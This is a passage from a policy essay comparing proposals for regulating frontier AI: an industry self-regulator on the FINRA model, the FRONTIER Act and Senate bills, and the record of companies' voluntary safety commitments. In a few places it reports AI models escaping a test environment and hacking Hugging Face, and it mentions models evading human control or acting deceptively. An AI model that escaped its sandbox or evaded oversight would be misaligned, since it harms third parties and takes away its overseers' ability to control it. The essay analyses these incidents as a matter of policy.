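FINRA has itself been challenged under this doctrine. It tried to expel Alpine Securities through a fast procedure, and in 2024 a federal appeals court held that FINRA probably could not do so before the SEC had reviewed the merits of the case. FINRA changed its rules, and in April 2026, as Hoefer notes, a district court rejected Alpine's broader challenge. An SRO is therefore legally possible, but it needs a government agency to review its harshest decisions before they take effect.

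Thomas designs his supervisor with this in mind. The agency would have to approve each new rule. It could also order the SRO to propose a rule on a given subject by a deadline, and write its own if the response was inadequate. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission can already give such orders to the power-grid body, and the SEC can rewrite the rules of the bodies it supervises. Together, these two powers would also help with a lazy SRO, which could otherwise write one set of rules and then stop.

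After the Supreme Court's ruling in *Trump v. Slaughter*, the president will probably be able to fire whoever runs the supervising agency. Thomas hopes that the SRO's own board will provide independence, since the president could not fire its members. But if the courts insist that the supervisor can edit the SRO's rules, a president can influence those rules through the supervisor. Thomas would limit the subjects on which the supervisor may edit, require it to give reasons and let courts review disputes. These limits would help, but they could not make the SRO fully independent of the White House.

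Antitrust law is the next obstacle. If Google, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed among themselves to delay their next models by three months, a court could treat them as a cartel, however good their reasons. FINRA can coordinate the conduct of competing brokers because Congress wrote the system into law. An AI body would need a similar exemption, especially under Hassabis's plan, which allows for a coordinated slowdown among the leading developers.

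Only Congress can combine compulsory membership, binding rules, an antitrust exemption and a supervising agency with real powers. Thomas proposes using the Defense Production Act in the interim. This 1950 law lets the president organise industry for national defence. The president could sponsor a voluntary agreement among developers, with protection from antitrust suits. The developers would form an early version of the SRO and submit testing guidelines to CAISI, and the government could then limit its AI purchases to companies that followed the approved guidelines.

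This is the most practical part of his proposal, because it could start without a vote in Congress. But it could not force anyone to join, and a developer that sells little to the government could stay out without losing much. It also relies on CAISI, whose director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after about three months. According to Kahn, the administration had replaced its first choice for director because he had once worked for Anthropic. An agency that turns away people who have worked at leading developers will struggle to supervise those developers.

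### Whether the industry would control its own regulator

The obvious objection to an SRO is that the companies would run it for their own benefit. Kahn collected some of the many criticisms of FINRA. Senator Elizabeth Warren has repeatedly accused it of favouring the brokerages that fund it over the investors it should protect. Brad Bennett, a former head of enforcement there, said that some large brokerages find it cheaper to pay an occasional multimillion-dollar fine than to comply. FINRA also gained the power to warn investors about high-risk firms by labelling them "restricted", but it labelled none in the first year. SLCG Economic Consulting, which advises lawyers in securities cases, found at least 13 firms that it thought deserved the label.

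Older scandals are worse. In 1994, economists noticed that Nasdaq dealers were avoiding prices in odd eighths of a dollar, which kept their profit margins wide. FINRA's predecessor was supposed to supervise them. Bernie Madoff later ran his enormous fraud from a brokerage that belonged to the same self-regulatory system.

Thomas replies that the system improved after these failures. The SEC required more public representation on boards after the odd-eighths affair, and FINRA created a whistleblower office after Madoff. He also says a handful of AI developers would be much easier to watch than thousands of brokers. Both points are fair, but he argues for acting early because some harms from AI could be irreversible, and improving after each failure is much less reassuring if the harm can't be undone.

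The small number of members also makes capture easier. Losing one brokerage would hardly affect FINRA. If an AI body had a dozen members paying equal fees, each would supply about 8% of the budget and would be among the most powerful companies in the country.

In April, Thomas wanted to give every member firm a seat on the board. Under his tougher July design, a new independent member would need majority support from both the industry's representatives and the existing independent members, and the supervisor could veto the choice. His charge on computing power would also spread the cost beyond the developers. However, Google, Amazon and Microsoft all build AI models and rent out computing power, so some of the largest contributors would still have an interest in protecting their own models.

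Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy would take more of the work away from the industry. In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, they compare a body funded by its members to the credit-rating agencies before 2008, which took their fees from the companies whose debt they rated. They would let AI companies pay for shared testing equipment, but not for defining "safe". Organisations with a record of serving the public, such as the research institute RAND, would run the tests. This is a better safeguard than a well-balanced board, but it would need a neutral source of money, most obviously Congress.

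In *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework*, Steele (2026) draws a stricter lesson from finance, arguing that self-regulatory organizations (SROs) can play a narrow role but cannot replace public oversight. Thomas would probably agree, since the government supervisor he proposes keeps the power to overrule the industry, but he and Steele differ over how often the supervisor would use that power.

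Capture can also begin before the body exists, when its scope is decided. Google's paper proposes that the FARO handle cyberattacks and weapons, leaving chatbots, jobs and copyright mostly to existing law. Tech Policy Press' *Google's AI Governance Plan Draws the Boundaries of What Counts as Harm* objects that this lets Google help define what counts as an AI problem. There is a good case for the narrow scope Google proposes, because a narrow body is easier to run well, but the company that benefits from that scope should not set it.

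### Newcomers and open-weight models

An industry that writes its own rules can write them to keep competitors out. Thomas thinks this is a smaller danger in AI than among brokers, because a frontier model already costs billions of dollars to develop and the price of extra tests will not deter anyone who can afford to build one. He would also have the supervisor decide who counts as a frontier developer, because established companies would otherwise define the term to suit themselves. Hassabis would exempt everyone below the frontier, including most start-ups and universities.

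This answer works for a rich new competitor but less well for open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and alter. Their developers often earn nothing from a particular user and have little reason to pay for an American safety test. Thomas would therefore put the duty on the American companies that deploy the models. The supervisor would keep a register of approved models, tested at public expense, and companies could deploy only those. A company would also have to declare, under penalty, that it had not altered the model to weaken its safeguards.

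Cloud companies would not be allowed to offer a foreign model with closed weights until the SRO had certified the American version. Foreign developers would have to follow the rules but would get no vote on them. Thomas concedes that a determined person could still reach a banned model and expects the system to cover businesses better than individuals.

The members of an AI SRO would have a strong commercial interest in the rules on open models. In July the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, a model that rivalled more expensive American systems, and AI-related shares fell. Strict rules on open models would help the companies that sell closed ones. Thomas is right to give these rules to the supervisor instead of the SRO. Hassabis would put open-source representatives on the board, which would at least let them object before a rule took effect.

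To guard against a cartel, Hoefer suggests letting any compulsory system expire after five years unless Congress votes to renew it. The SRO would then have to show that it had improved security without coming to serve mainly the largest companies. But the companies' lobbyists would also get a new chance to weaken the law every five years.

### Who would see the test results

Google wants auditors to send their final reports to the FARO confidentially, after the audited company has had a chance to respond to the findings and plan corrections. Some secrecy is unavoidable, because a report that explains how to get past a model's safeguards would be very useful to a criminal. But if everything stays secret, the public cannot tell whether the regulator is strict or has been captured by the companies it oversees.

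Finance offers little guidance on security. Nguyen and colleagues point out that no FINRA examination has ever produced information that was itself a national security asset. An AI tester would routinely produce such information. It would also have early access to every leading company's unreleased models, which would make it one of the world's most attractive targets for spies.

Their solution is to publish results in tiers. The public would see an unclassified rating, the developer would see detailed findings about its own model, and only people with security clearance would see the most dangerous details. The public could use the rating without those details, just as a car buyer can use a crash-test rating without knowing how to sabotage the brakes. They want the tiers in place from the start, because officials tend to classify more and more when nobody has set limits. Publishing in tiers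 seems clearly better than Google's approach.

A rating is only as reliable as the tests behind it, and there is no settled science of testing frontier models. Companies also change their models after release. Nguyen and colleagues would therefore certify a company's processes and monitoring rather than treat a one-time test as proof of safety. They would also use agreements lasting several years to cover both companies' funding and access to their models. At present, a developer can decide what an outside tester may see for each release.

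### Cato's case against copying FINRA

The Cato article accepts that private experts can help regulate AI but questions whether one body should do everything. It cites finance, where the SEC started with reserve powers and gained much more control after Congress changed the law in 1975. The private bodies survived, but federal officials decided more and more of what those bodies could do.

Cato expects the same to happen in AI, only faster. An AI body could stop a company from selling a product that had cost billions of dollars. The courts would demand close government supervision of any private organisation with that much power, which would bring back the approvals, appeals and delays that self-regulation was supposed to avoid.

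Its alternative is several smaller bodies, each supervised by an agency that already knows the subject. A body for hacking might answer to the federal cybersecurity agency, and one for biology to the health department. CAISI would decide which models count as frontier and set a minimum standard for testing. The private bodies could update their methods freely, but a government agency would make or promptly review any decision to punish a company or block a release.

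Cato is persuasive about the law, and Thomas had already moved toward its position by July, when he left the heaviest penalties mainly to the supervisor. Dividing oversight by subject is harder to defend. The developer of a frontier model would have to satisfy several bodies, and it is unclear who would be responsible for a model that escapes its developer's control, because no existing agency covers that risk. Cutbacks at the cybersecurity agency also make it a poor candidate for new duties. Cato itself warns that companies might choose the most lenient body, although it thinks a common federal minimum would limit the damage.

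### Competing private bodies

More than a year before Hassabis's essay, Dean Ball (2025) proposed a voluntary system in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*. A federal or state commission would license several private bodies to set safety standards, and each body would audit the developers that joined it every year. In return, those developers would be protected from lawsuits over harm that users cause with their models. If a customer used a certified model to run a fraud, for example, the victims could sue the customer but not the developer.

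The protection would not cover a developer that had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. It also would not cover harm from the developer's own use of a model, so a company whose model broke out of a test and hacked somebody would still face a lawsuit. Ball suggests that lawmakers could remove or weaken the protection for the largest disasters, such as those causing more than $500 million of damage.

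Competition should keep the private bodies efficient, but it could also reward the most lenient one. To discourage leniency, Ball proposes letting the commission revoke a body's licence if it finds that the body has ignored violations. Every developer certified by that body would then lose its legal protection. This would give careful developers a reason to avoid a body that also certifies careless ones.

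This is clever, but it may not work with so few developers. If one body certified OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, revoking its licence would immediately expose most of the American frontier industry to lawsuits, including companies that had done nothing wrong, and a commission might never dare to do it. Thomas argues that the small, specialised bodies Ball also wants to allow would have too few members to put much pressure on each other to behave. Thomas's more basic objection is that a voluntary system cannot stop a race, because the developer most willing to cut corners can decline to join.

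Companies will also have less reason to join and accept audits if courts decide that developers are not responsible for what their users do, because the legal protection they get in return will be worth very little. Ball's system would still need a law, since private bodies cannot give anyone immunity from lawsuits. One federal draft, the Great American AI Act, also uses licensed private auditors but makes participation mandatory. According to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*, frontier developers would have to hire an auditor licensed by CAISI.

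## The case for binding federal law, and the charge that it is heavy-handed

Supporters of binding law want Congress to put developers' safety duties in a statute and let public officials enforce them, but they disagree about what those duties should be. By September 2026, members of Congress had introduced dozens of bills to regulate the AI industry or help it grow, according to Bullis (2026), in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*. Democrats generally favoured stricter rules than Republicans, but Touchberry (2026), in *Congress faces AI test as debate explodes over industry regulation*, found lawmakers "all over the map" even within their own parties. Whether binding law is heavy-handed depends on the bill, since some would require little more of developers than filling in a form, while one would ban the most advanced AI outright.

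### From incident reports to a ban

The lightest bills would only require developers to share information. PYMNTS's *House Republican Introduces Bill Requiring AI Firms to Report Serious Safety Incidents* (2026) describes one from June that would make them report safety failures and security breaches. The government would then not have to rely on companies to disclose accidents voluntarily.

The strictest audits in the FRONTIER Act, a House bill, would give an outside evaluator continuing access to a developer's staff, records and systems, which is close to embedding the evaluator in the company.

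Other bills would make developers hand their models to the government for testing. Senator Mark Warner, the vice chair of the Intelligence Committee, proposed this in July in the *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026*. Developers would have to give the National Security Agency their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, at least 21 days before release. According to PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026*, a company that did not comply would pay at least $100,000 for each day the model stayed available. But the agency could not stop the release or insist on a fix. *From voluntary engagement to mandatory access*, by the law firm King & Spalding, describes this as a mandatory checkpoint without a formal licensing regime. An older Senate bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, would also require developers to take part in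 a federal evaluation programme. According to LegisLetter's summary of the bill, the programme would run for up to seven years unless Congress renewed it.

A stricter group of bills would let officials order a company to act. Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act days after OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a test. The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026) explains that developers would have to remain able to slow down, suspend or shut down their models, and the Homeland Security Department could order emergency action. In September the Senate blocked Republican Senator John Kennedy's attempt to advance a similar bill, the AI Emergency Button Act, according to The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI 'kill switch' bill amid debate over superintelligence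 risks* (2026).

In mid-September, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a draft in which Senate negotiators went further. The draft combined the power to block unsafe models with a duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to prevent harm. It would also have overridden state AI laws.

A power to block is still weaker than licensing, because it lets a developer go ahead without approval unless officials object. The difference is greatest when the agency is short of staff, since it may then let every model through, whereas under licensing the same shortage delays every model.

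The most restrictive proposal is a bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and other lawmakers unveiled on 23 September, which would permanently ban artificial superintelligence and create a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). Superintelligence usually means AI that far exceeds people at almost every mental task. Some campaigners would also stop work on AI that improves itself, because they expect that to be the quickest way to superintelligence.

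### The FRONTIER Act

The most detailed bill comes from Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan. It began as part of their Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft they published on 4 June with four colleagues (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). The draft's first title covers frontier AI, and later titles cover subjects as varied as international cooperation and liquid cooling.

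In July the sponsors introduced a stand-alone bill drawn from the frontier part (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). Three Republicans and two Democrats sponsor it, and it went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science Committee, according to LegiScan's page on the *FRONTIER Act*.

The sponsors also changed some of the rules. *Congress moves at tech pace* compares the two texts and points out that developers would have 72 hours to report an incident instead of 15 days, and that a new public register would list the larger developers. The June draft would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years. The new bill limits preemption to laws on catastrophic risk that require transparency, audits or incident reports. The sponsors have the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois in mind. States could still protect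 children, regulate how people use AI and apply their general laws.

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026) applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 calculations. Its duties grow with the size of the company, and companies in each tier must also meet the duties of the tiers below.

| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any company that has trained, or started to train, a model above the limit | Publish a report on each new model; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
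| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI development spending over three years | Publish a safety framework and follow it; hire an outside auditor every year; join the public register; report on risks from internal use, normally every three months |
| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI development spending over three years | Hire a government-licensed verifier, which reports at least every six months |

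An auditor would check each year whether a company had followed its own framework. This is the same weakness as in the accord's audits, but a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would set minimum requirements for the frameworks. The company could not make the auditor's pay depend on the result, and it would have to publish the report, with redactions, within 30 days.

The verifier has the harder task of judging whether the framework is good enough. It sends its report to the Under Secretary and the company at the same time, so the company cannot soften it first. The Under Secretary must revoke the licence of a verifier whose approved models turn out to have inadequate safeguards, unless the verifier had warned of the problem and the company ignored its advice. This gives the verifier a good reason to report problems in writing, even though the company pays it.

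The bill would also improve on the accord's coverage. Amazon and Microsoft stayed out of the accord, but under the bill they would have the same duties as their competitors if they have trained a model above the limit, which seems likely.

OpenAI's hack of Hugging Face shows how the bill would work in practice. *Congress moves at tech pace* notes that three of the bill's four kinds of critical safety incident do not require harm. One of them is loss of control of a model, so OpenAI would have had to report the escape within 72 hours of learning about it, even if its models had not damaged anything.

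The government is less likely to have been able to stop the model. The Commerce Secretary could suspend or restrict a model only after finding an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill defines a catastrophe as a single incident with more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also have caused it in certain ways, such as by helping with a weapon, carrying out a cyberattack by itself or evading human control. A hack of one company would probably fall short, unless the models seemed ready to do something much worse.

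The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) sets out the limits on this emergency power. A provisional order lasts up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, and the Secretary can renew a final order only with a new finding. The company can demand a fast hearing, where the Secretary has to justify the order, and can then go to court. If it defies the order, it faces fines of up to $10 million a day, and wilful violations are a crime. Most other violations of the Act would carry fines of up to $1 million a day.

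State attorneys general who sign up to receive incident reports could also sue over most violations. This is a useful safeguard if the administration is reluctant to act.

The bill is due for a revision, and the thresholds need it most. The Under Secretary may raise the limits on computing power, revenue and spending but may not lower them. This seems backwards because training methods are becoming more efficient, so a model trained with fewer than 10^26 calculations could one day be as dangerous as one trained with more today. The company-size test also has a gap. A developer counts as large only if it exceeds both the revenue and spending limits, so one that sells nothing stays in the lowest tier however much it spends. Safe Superintelligence, for example, has no product on sale, yet *Congress moves at tech pace* puts its value at $32 billion.

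### The Senate bill that one objection stopped

On 29 September, the day of the accord, Warner asked the Senate to pass a stricter bill than his July one. *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* (Belmore, 2026) identifies it as the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act of 2026. Warner sought unanimous consent, which a single senator can block, and Republican Ted Cruz objected.

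Warner's bill would have created an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department with the power to set enforceable technical standards and security controls (Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House*, 2026). Frontier developers would have had to adopt safety plans and give the board access to each new model at least 45 days before release. They would have had 30 days to report an incident, or 72 hours if it posed an imminent threat to national security. These deadlines were more lenient than the FRONTIER Act's, which allows 72 hours for every critical incident.

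Cruz said the bill gave the board and the Commerce Department too much authority, and he would prefer a role for "independent judges". He also wanted a federal standard to deal with the "patchwork" of state laws and warned against legislating "hastily or in a closed manner".

He had a point about haste, since the bill did not yet have a number. But as chair of the Senate Commerce Committee, Cruz was well placed to offer it a hearing. He was also working on his own bill about catastrophic risk with Democrat Amy Klobuchar and the Republican leader, John Thune. On the same day, Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that bipartisan talks had stalled.

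The objection is weak evidence of how a vote would have gone. Warner claimed he had not met a member of either party who thought Congress could do nothing. That same day, Republican Josh Hawley called for compulsory testing before release. Two weeks earlier, he and Democrat Richard Blumenthal had pressed congressional leaders for a vote on their own AI bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*).

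### The case for making the duties compulsory

Trahan argues that companies should not "grade their own homework". Her argument does not depend on AI executives being dishonest. Brian Schatz, a co-sponsor of Warner's September bill, asked the Senate whether companies heading for "the biggest IPOs in human history" (first sales of shares to the public) would put safety ahead of the share price. Even a conscientious executive who delays a model by two months has to explain the lost sales to investors, which is much easier if the law requires the delay.

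Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, argues that decisions about the public interest need public authority. This is the strongest argument for a statute, because it would still apply if companies kept every promise. Suppose a new model would speed up medical research but slightly raise the chance of an engineered pandemic. Its developer knows best how it works, but that does not entitle the developer to decide how much danger everyone else should accept.

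Wheeler's argument also counts against parts of the FRONTIER Act. Under the bill, a developer's safeguards are acceptable if they ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A private verifier, paid by the developer, would judge this first. The Under Secretary licenses the verifiers and sees their reports, so the public has some say, but officials can overrule a developer directly only in an emergency. Warner's board, with its enforceable standards, fits Wheeler's principle better.

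The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, warns that weak rules can legitimise business as usual. A developer that has passed a federal audit can tell customers, journalists and juries that it obeys the law. If the audit was easy, the public is worse off than with no audit, because people trust the developer more without having more reason to. Preemption increases this danger, since a weak federal law could replace stronger state ones. In June, Roll Call reported one safety group's complaint that the Great American AI Act does too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

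This is a good reason to reject a weak law that overrides the states, but a poor one to reject every modest law. A law requiring incident reports, for example, would give Congress evidence for stricter rules later without certifying that anything is safe.

### Why some developers ask for a law

PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) reports that several technology CEOs called for regulation in September, while Trump and Congress were in no hurry to act. The companies that want a law do not all agree on what it should say.

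OpenAI calls its approach "reverse federalism", in which large states pass similar laws first and those laws then become the model for a national standard. This helps explain how the company could endorse the Illinois audit law and also be the most supportive of the Senate Commerce Committee's talks, as Gold and Wu (2026) reported in *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress*. If the states agree with each other, OpenAI has one set of rules to follow, and that remains true if Congress then takes over.

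Anthropic has moved towards supporting stronger regulation. In 2025 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, opposed a ten-year ban on state AI laws as "too blunt" and asked Congress to make developers disclose their testing methods and plans for reducing risk (Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*). By the summer of 2026 he wanted a regulator that could block a release, much as aviation regulators, rather than airlines, decide whether a new aircraft is safe to carry passengers.

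Developers may also want a statute because it can protect them from the government. In June, the Commerce Department took Anthropic's models off the market using export controls, which Congress did not design for that purpose. The FRONTIER Act would make its emergency orders the only way for federal officials to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. The company would get written reasons, a deadline and review by a judge. Officials could still try to use another law by giving a different reason, such as espionage, but that would be harder than it was in June.

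Critics suspect the companies have a simpler motive for supporting rules: the rules favour those already ahead. A company with 2,000 lawyers can handle long compliance forms more easily than a company with two. The companies also have early access to the people who write the rules. Semafor reported that when senators were drafting their catastrophic-risk bill, frontier developers and advocacy groups gave staff feedback on a text that the public could not read.

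The suspicion is weak for the FRONTIER Act if we consider only cost. A developer needs a verifier only if it has spent at least $10 billion on AI over three years, so a start-up would pay nothing for one. For a developer above that threshold, even a fee of $30 million a year would be less than 1% of its average yearly spending on AI development.

The suspicion is stronger for licensing. Every developer would have to wait for approval, and the wait would hurt a new company with one model more than it would hurt Google, which can sell its older models in the meantime. The suspicion is also stronger for strict rules on open-weight models, because those rules would hurt the leading companies' cheapest competitors. The leading companies' support for a law is therefore weak evidence that the law is good for the public, and Congress would do better to judge each duty separately.

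### Four objections to binding rules

The Cato Institute, the libertarian magazine *Reason* and the technology writer Ben Lorica, among others, have argued against binding AI rules. Between them, they object that the definitions are vague, the rules are slow, small firms pay too much and American developers would lose ground to China. These objections are serious, but they apply to some proposals much more than to others.

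One objection to binding federal law is that vague definitions could leave a company unable to tell whether it is breaking the law. This objection is strong against the Senate draft's duty of care, because nobody knows yet what "reasonable" care means for a frontier model, and courts could take years to settle it. It is even stronger against a ban on superintelligence, because a developer might not know it had built a superintelligence until afterwards, and the ban would need a clear line well before that point.

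The FRONTIER Act defines precisely which models it covers but is less precise about how much risk is acceptable. If a model has large medical benefits and a one in a thousand chance of contributing to a disaster, two honest verifiers could disagree about whether it is acceptable. The emergency power is also vague. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending catastrophic risk", but a catastrophic risk need only be foreseeable and material. A bold Secretary could argue that any dangerous model presents such a risk now, while a cautious one might wait until an attack was about to happen. Congress could fix this by requiring evidence that serious harm is likely within a set number of days.

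Reporting bills largely escape the objection, provided that they list the incidents that count.

Supporters of binding law often underestimate how long its rules would take to have an effect. If the FRONTIER Act became law on 1 July 2027, the Under Secretary would have until late December to write the licensing rules. If the first verifier then got its licence in March 2028, the largest developers would have a year from that date to hire one, and the first report could arrive as late as September 2029. By contrast, the accord gave its signers three months to hire an auditor. Congress could shorten the wait by letting experienced evaluators start under temporary licences.

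The bill does better at keeping its rules up to date after that. The Under Secretary must review the requirements for safety frameworks every year, and a verifier can lose its licence if its methods become obsolete. This is a good answer to the complaint that a statute ties its rules to the technology of the year it was passed.

Delays would be the biggest problem under licensing, because every release would depend on the agency's speed. Warner's September bill is somewhere in the middle. Developers would have to show the board a nearly finished model 45 days before release, though they would not need to wait for an answer. Forty-five days is a long time when a competitor may release a better model next month.

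**Costs to small firms.** In a statement from his office, Rep. Jay Obernolte replies that the FRONTIER Act "focuses oversight on the largest developers and most advanced models". This is true of the expensive duties. Most small firms also could not train a model with more than 10^26 calculations.

One possible exception is a small company that downloads a very large open-weight model and fine-tunes it (trains it further to adapt it to a task). The bill counts the computing power used for the original training run as well as any later fine-tuning, so a literal reading could make that company a frontier developer. It would then have to publish a report on the model and meet the 72-hour deadline, with fines of up to $1 million a day. The sponsors probably do not intend this. A revised bill could count only the computing power that a company used itself, with a separate rule for companies that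 remove a model's safeguards.

A broad duty of care would be worse for small firms, which would need legal advice on an unclear standard and could not spread the cost over billions of dollars in sales. But the size of a company should not be the only test, because a small firm can still do great damage with a dangerous model.

Cruz described AI development as an economic and ideological race with China when he blocked Warner's bill. This is a weak objection to disclosure and audits, because writing a report does not make a model less capable, and developers can keep working while an auditor reads their files. Better security for model weights would even help the United States, since a competitor that steals a model gets its capabilities without having to develop them.

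The objection is much stronger against licensing, because licensing causes delays. It also applies to emergency orders, but only for the few models that officials have found to be extremely dangerous, and a short pause for those seems reasonable.

A binding law would also be hard to apply to Chinese companies. The FRONTIER Act covers any developer in "interstate or foreign commerce", which includes a Chinese company that offers its model to Americans. But the Justice Department would struggle to collect a fine from a company with no American office, and it could not recall a model that thousands of people had already downloaded. Thomas would instead regulate the American companies that deploy such models, but the bill puts its duties on developers.

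The Sanders ban is the most vulnerable to criticism of all, because if only the United States stopped, China might build superintelligence first. Supporters can reply that a machine nobody can control is dangerous whichever country builds it, so building it first would not make Americans safe. If they are right, a Chinese superintelligence would endanger Americans even with a ban at home, so the ban would need to be paired with an international agreement that includes inspections.

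## Whether AI companies have kept their own safety promises

Supporters of the accord and supporters of a statute disagree about whether AI companies can be relied on to do what they say. The evidence now covers more than three years, starting with promises that most of the accord's signers made to an earlier president.

### The 2023 commitments and how companies scored

On 21 July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight voluntary commitments at the White House. Eight more companies, including Nvidia, joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. Among other things, the companies promised to test their models for dangerous abilities, share information about risks, protect their model weights, reward outsiders who report flaws and publish reports on what their models can do. They intended the promises to last until laws covered the same subjects.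 Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI, but nobody cancelled the commitments, so they formally still apply.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) carried out the most thorough check on the commitments in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and answered them for all 16 companies, using only what each company had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored every question separately and agreed about three-quarters of the time. The whole team settled the disagreements.

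The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%. Meta scored 67%, Nvidia 50% and Apple 13%. xAI made no commitments in 2023, so it is the only developer covered by the accord that has no score.

Companies did worst on protecting model weights, averaging 17%, with eleven scoring zero. They averaged 34% on rewarding outsiders who report flaws. Only OpenAI and Anthropic could show that they shared safety information with the government, and no company got the point for helping citizens understand the technology. The best result, 92% for labelling AI-made sound and images, overstates how well companies did, because half of them made no such models and many of those got the points automatically.

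These scores measure what companies disclosed, which may differ from what they did. A company that guards its model weights well has good reasons not to describe how. Some points were also generous. Meta got one for protecting children because it works with child-safety organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child abuse material. Every company got the point for reporting its models' capabilities, but such reporting is also good advertising, so the promise probably changed their behaviour very little.

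The study is therefore strong evidence that the public could not tell whether companies had kept their word, but only weak evidence that they had broken it. Wang and colleagues recommended that future commitments be precise and that companies publish proof of what they have done. The accord's signers promised neither, although they agreed to hire outside auditors.

### How the companies rewrote their safety frameworks

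The companies' own safety frameworks are more specific than any commitment they have signed at the White House. In a frontier safety framework, a developer sets thresholds for when a model needs stronger safeguards. For example, a developer might promise to add filters and tighten security before releasing a model that can help a novice make a biological weapon.

Anthropic published the first of these safety frameworks, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. OpenAI followed in December with its Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind in May 2024 with its Frontier Safety Framework. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, count eleven companies that have followed Anthropic's example, and note that the frameworks also became a basis for laws in California, New York and the European Union. This is a success for voluntary action, but the companies have also repeatedly rewritten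 their frameworks.

| Date | Company | Change | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Anthropic | Tests models every six months instead of every three; widens an exception for when competitors lack equivalent safeguards | Looser |
| February 2025 | Google | Adds security levels and a plan for deceptive models; says its own adoption may depend on other companies | Mixed |
| April 2025 | OpenAI | Stops tracking persuasion as a danger; may lower its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards | Mostly looser |
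| May 2025 | Anthropic | Excludes more kinds of insider from its security standard; switches on stronger safeguards against chemical and biological weapons | Mixed |
| September 2025 | Google | Adds manipulation and resistance to human control; reviews more internal use | Tighter |
| February 2026 | Anthropic | Drops its commitment to pause; adds public risk reports and a list of safety goals | Looser on stopping, tighter on disclosure |
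| April 2026 | Anthropic | Lets its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, request outside reviews | Tighter |
| August 2026 | OpenAI | Requires more monitoring and security during training; starts to rewrite its framework | Tighter |

By April 2025, all three companies' safety promises allowed them to do less if their competitors did less. Each exception makes sense for the company that made it, but together they mean that one careless developer could lead several more careful companies to loosen their rules without anyone breaking a promise.

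Google has both revised its safety promises and interpreted them loosely. In 2023 it committed to publishing reports on significant new models. In March 2025 it made Gemini 2.5 Pro available to the public about three weeks before publishing a safety document for it, and described the release as experimental.

#### Anthropic's pause commitment

The most important change came on 24 February 2026, with version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy. The original policy, as quoted by PC Gamer, "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety work fell behind. Version 3.0 dropped that requirement. It also made a security standard designed to stop foreign governments from stealing model weights a recommendation for the whole industry instead of a company commitment.

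Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons for the decision. Its thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous, because its models passed most of the quick biology tests but those results were not enough to show that the models were dangerous. The federal government had become less interested in safety, and one company might be unable to build some of the strictest safeguards alone. The company also told reporters that the decision reflected "heightened competition", according to Firstpost.

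Williams and Freund disliked the new policy at first but later came to accept it. As they see it, Anthropic could have kept the commitment and fallen behind, kept it and used the exception for careless competitors, or dropped it and explained why. They prefer an honest explanation to a promise the company would not have kept. They also point out that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause. Anthropic did not lower any existing safeguard.

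The timing makes the change look worse. Anthropic decided on 10 February that its Claude Opus 4.6 model had not crossed the next threshold for automating AI research, but said it was becoming "increasingly difficult" to be sure, according to the policy's change log (Anthropic, 2026). Crossing that threshold would have required Anthropic to publish an argument that it had dealt with the risks. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy replaced the threshold with a higher one. However, Anthropic had already chosen to write a risk report on Opus 4.6, so the public lost less than the wording suggests.

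Anthropic's earlier lapses show both the strengths and the weaknesses of self-policing. In October 2024 it admitted to finishing a round of tests three days late, among other small failures. Few companies would have published that. But it then doubled the time allowed between tests, on the grounds that rushed tests were worse. Under a regulator, the company would have had to ask permission for that change, though it might have received it.

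### The 2026 incidents

In early July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research model that only OpenAI staff used could hack. The company had reduced the models' safeguards for the test. The models got out of the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

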